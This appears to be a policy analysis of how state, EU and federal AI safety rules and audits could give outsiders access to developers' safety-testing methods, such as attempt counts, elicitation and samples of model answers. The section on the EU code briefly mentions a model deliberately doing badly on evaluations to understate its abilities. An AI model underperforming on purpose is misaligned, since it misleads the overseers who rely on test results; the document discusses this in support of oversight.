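New York's attorney general, Letitia James, can't sue under the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January. On 17 November, she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in her office and develop policy proposals, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James said hiring was under way.

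California Attorney General Bonta is setting up a comparable AI accountability programme, he told Reuters in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was also investigating sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, a matter outside SB 53.

Who these offices hire will affect which cases they can bring. Lawyers can easily spot a missing report or a late filing. To show that a developer called a weak test rigorous, the offices will also need people who can read test logs and judge how much more the model could have done than the test showed.

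## Rules and audits that could reach the test methods

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give outsiders no express right to see how a developer ran its safety tests, but several newer rules, agreements and proposals could give some outsiders access.

| Instrument | Who could see the test methods | How closely | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules under New York's RAISE Act | DIGIT or the public | As closely as DIGIT's rule required | 2027 at the earliest |
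| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the developer hires | As far as needed to check compliance | 2028 |
| California's 2026 laws on AI auditors | A state-recognised auditor, if a company uses one | Depends on the audit | No clear date for frontier developers |
| Access agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and a few other organisations | Very closely at Anthropic, within an agreed scope at OpenAI | Autumn 2026 |
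| The EU's code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Closely, including elicitation and samples of the model's answers | Now |
| The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | A licensed verifier and the Commerce Department | Closely enough to judge whether the company's safety work is adequate | Probably 2028 or later, if Congress passes it |
| The White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | Not yet clear | Companies must hire one by 31 December 2026 |

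### New York's rulemaking power

DIGIT may write rules to implement the RAISE Act. It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, according to the text published by the New York State Senate (2026). One example in the act is requiring developers to send their frameworks to DIGIT. Developers already publish their frameworks, so this would change little by itself, but DIGIT could ask for the unredacted versions.

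The act's examples aren't a complete list, so DIGIT could probably ask for testing detail too. A rule could require each summary of a capability evaluation to state the test conditions that the Larch 2 summary left out, which would add only a few lines.

DIGIT could require developers to publish those lines or to file them confidentially. Confidential filing would be legally difficult, because the act exempts only incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's freedom of information law. For anything else, a developer would have to rely on that law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets, which might not cover ordinary details like the number of attempts.

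A developer could also challenge the rule in court, arguing that lawmakers had removed the duty to keep replicable test records and that DIGIT couldn't restore it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on smoking, partly because the legislature had tried and failed to agree on the subject. But the council had relied on a very general mandate, whereas the RAISE Act expressly mentions new reporting requirements. The rule would probably survive if it required only a short list of test conditions, but it would be at more risk if it restored the full replication records.

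DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December 2026. Its rulemaking power takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, and New York normally allows 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a permanent rule is unlikely before spring.

Staffing may delay it further. DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, Spangler reported in September. Writing a good rule on test conditions also requires people who have run such tests. Some of that expertise could come from a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University, which will run its own tests of frontier systems and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will help DIGIT review companies'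 frameworks, Chip Dispatch reports. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models or to versions without refusals, so unless companies cooperate, it will mostly test models that any customer can buy.

California has no comparable power. OES can make rules about incident reporting, mainly to let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. The legislature would probably have to pass another law to make developers disclose how many attempts a model got in testing.

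### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

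The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, so the enacted wording may differ. Most of that text copies California's law. It also requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but this format doesn't make vague claims easier to verify.

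The important addition is an audit of whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

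The three ways of reporting Larch 2's weak hacking test would lead to different results in such an audit. If the framework promised testing by an outside laboratory and the developer skipped it, the auditor should find out quickly. If the report called the test "rigorous", the auditor could see in the log that it used one attempt per task and no tools, and conclude that the statement was misleading. If the framework promised only "automated evaluations" and the report described the test frankly, the developer would pass despite the weak test, because the auditor checks compliance.

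Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that the processes work as intended. That description is fair if "as intended" means as the developer intended, because SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer's intentions were good enough.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the audit's method, which is different from the method of the safety tests. An auditor could therefore write a complete report without giving the number of attempts made in those tests.

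Still, the audit makes it harder for the developer to omit details instead of redacting them, because the auditor writes the report. If the auditor writes that "the model had one attempt at each task", the developer needs a legal ground to redact it. The developer must publish the redacted report and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. State officials get the same redacted copy and would need a subpoena to see the rest.

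The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The text limits this problem by barring each from having a financial interest in the other and by forbidding payment that depends on the result. It also requires the auditor to have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and few firms may qualify by 2028. The text sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first published report might not appear until 2029.

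### California's laws on AI auditors

Two laws from California's 2026 session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system for AI auditing, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) reports that the governor's office calls them the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. WilmerHale, however, counts California as the third state to pass such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

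The laws seem to deal more with who can act as a recognised auditor than with which frontier developers must hire one. WilmerHale advises companies to monitor developments because outside audits "may become an increasingly important component" of compliance, which suggests that large developers do not already have a firm duty to commission them.

Recognition could still be useful, because SB 53 doesn't define a third-party evaluator. A developer could make a binding promise in its framework to use a state-recognised verifier. The legislature could also later require audits without first deciding who is qualified to do them.

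### Outside assessors inside the companies

The closest access outside evaluators have had so far was given voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

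OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations are more restricted. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor working inside the company can learn things that a yearly auditor might miss. If testers try five versions of a prompt and report only the one with the lowest score, an auditor who receives the final results may never hear about the other four. The resident assessor could ask to see them that week. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report had already shown how much internal documents can change an outsider's opinion of a safeguard.

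The public sees much less than the assessors do, and the companies can end the arrangements. A developer could make its commitment firmer by including the assessors' access in its legal framework.

### The European code of practice

The European Union already has most of what the two states left out. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws.

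The chapter requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, to avoid underestimating a model and to reduce the chance that it deliberately does badly. The code mentions improving prompts, giving the model extra training, and adjusting its tools, the software around it and the computing power it uses while working. Testers must also match the effort that relevant attackers could realistically make. If criminals could plausibly train away a model's refusals and let it try a hacking task fifty times, a test that gave the released version one attempt would fall well short of this requirement.

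A developer must then send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on the model. Besides the results, it must explain:

- how it ran the evaluations, what tasks they contained and how it scored them
- how it drew out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with those of people, where it has a human baseline, and with other versions of the model
- what access and resources it gave internal and external testers

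The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. With these samples, an official can check how the model responded instead of relying on a summary. If three of five "failed" hacking attempts were refusals, the official would know that the low score was a poor measure of the model's ability.

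This list includes almost every question that readers of the Larch 2 summary couldn't answer. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets a summarised version only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Californians may therefore be unable to read an explanation of how a model was tested, even though the developer has already sent it to the AI Office.

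When the code came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

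Companies can disagree about what the standard means by "state of the art" elicitation, and officials need enough expertise to notice a weak effort. But the code weakens the claim that describing test conditions is too much work. If New York required the same facts, a company that already writes the European report would mostly just need to send the state a copy.

### Licensed verifiers in Congress

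The most detailed federal proposal is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The text dated 22 July would create two layers of outside checks.

The lower layer resembles the Illinois audit and shares much of its wording. Every large frontier developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. "Large" would mean more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. That would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion but had only $60 million in revenue, which California and New York both put in their lower tier.

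The upper layer would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use and show its independence from the AI industry. It would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, so a company could no longer pass just by meeting weak commitments.

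The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the department at least every six months. Each report would have to describe the verifier's methods and any limits on its access. The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Officials could see the unredacted report and the material behind it on request. If they thought a developer had blacked out too much of the public version, they could ask the department to review the redactions.

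The federal bill goes further than the Illinois law on almost every point that matters for testing, but it would take time to produce reports. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the department licensed the first verifier able to take a client on 1 October 2027, developers would have until 1 October 2028 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029.

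Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also lead the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, certify the verifiers, and would give CAISI $300 million over three fiscal years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those verifiers, too, would judge both compliance and adequacy. Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state law, and Republicans objected that regulation could hold back innovation.

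### What preemption would remove

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from regulating much of the same subject. States could not "adopt or enforce" any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure of the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests for catastrophic risk.

The word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it was already in force. Developers would reply that Congress plainly meant to replace the state laws, since it listed their contents almost item by item. A future DIGIT rule on testing detail would be much harder to defend than SB 53, because it would be new under any interpretation.

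The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so it would normally begin when the bill became law. But developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. If a court decided that the state laws were preempted immediately, nobody could enforce the framework a developer had published under state law, and for up to a year there might be no federal one to replace it. The one-year delay does not apply to the duty to publish a transparency report.

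States would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could choose to receive confidential federal reports and sue over violations, and they could still use general laws that don't target AI developers. California's unfair competition case against OpenAI looks like one that could continue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump's administration also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments it obtained directly from companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) WilmerHale describes company executives' support for the policy as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

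Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House set that month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know those standards.

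The accord is the fastest route to an audit, a year ahead of Illinois, but the least certain to reveal anything about test methods. An auditor of internal controls might check that a safety committee met and signed the required form, but not ask how many attempts the model got. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that hired no auditor would break its promise but not the law. If it falsely told the public that it had hired one, though, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

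### One national rule or several

The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. Levi and colleagues also warn that a patchwork is emerging. Developers do face different deadlines for reporting incidents, and from 2028 one state will require an audit that the other two don't. If ten more states each wrote their own list of test conditions, companies could spend more time reformatting results than improving tests.

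For now the conflict is limited, because the three states' laws share most of their text and a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says they already form "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Readers anywhere in the country can also see what a developer publishes to comply with one state's law.

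A better argument for a federal rule is that the federal government is better equipped than the states. It has specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, can handle classified results, and already tests models through CAISI. A single licensed verifier with full access would probably learn more about a company's tests than three state offices reading the same summary.

The main argument for keeping state law is that Congress hasn't passed anything. Before signing SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to act because many were captive to special interests, according to the Daily Herald. States can also try different approaches. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. The first Illinois audits should also help show whether compliance checks find many problems, unless a federal law ends the audits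 before any take place.

The two aims are easier to reconcile than they appear in the debate. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, as some environmental laws do. If it wants a single rule, it could delay overriding state laws until licensed verifiers have delivered their first reports. State duties would then end only once someone is checking the tests under the federal rule.
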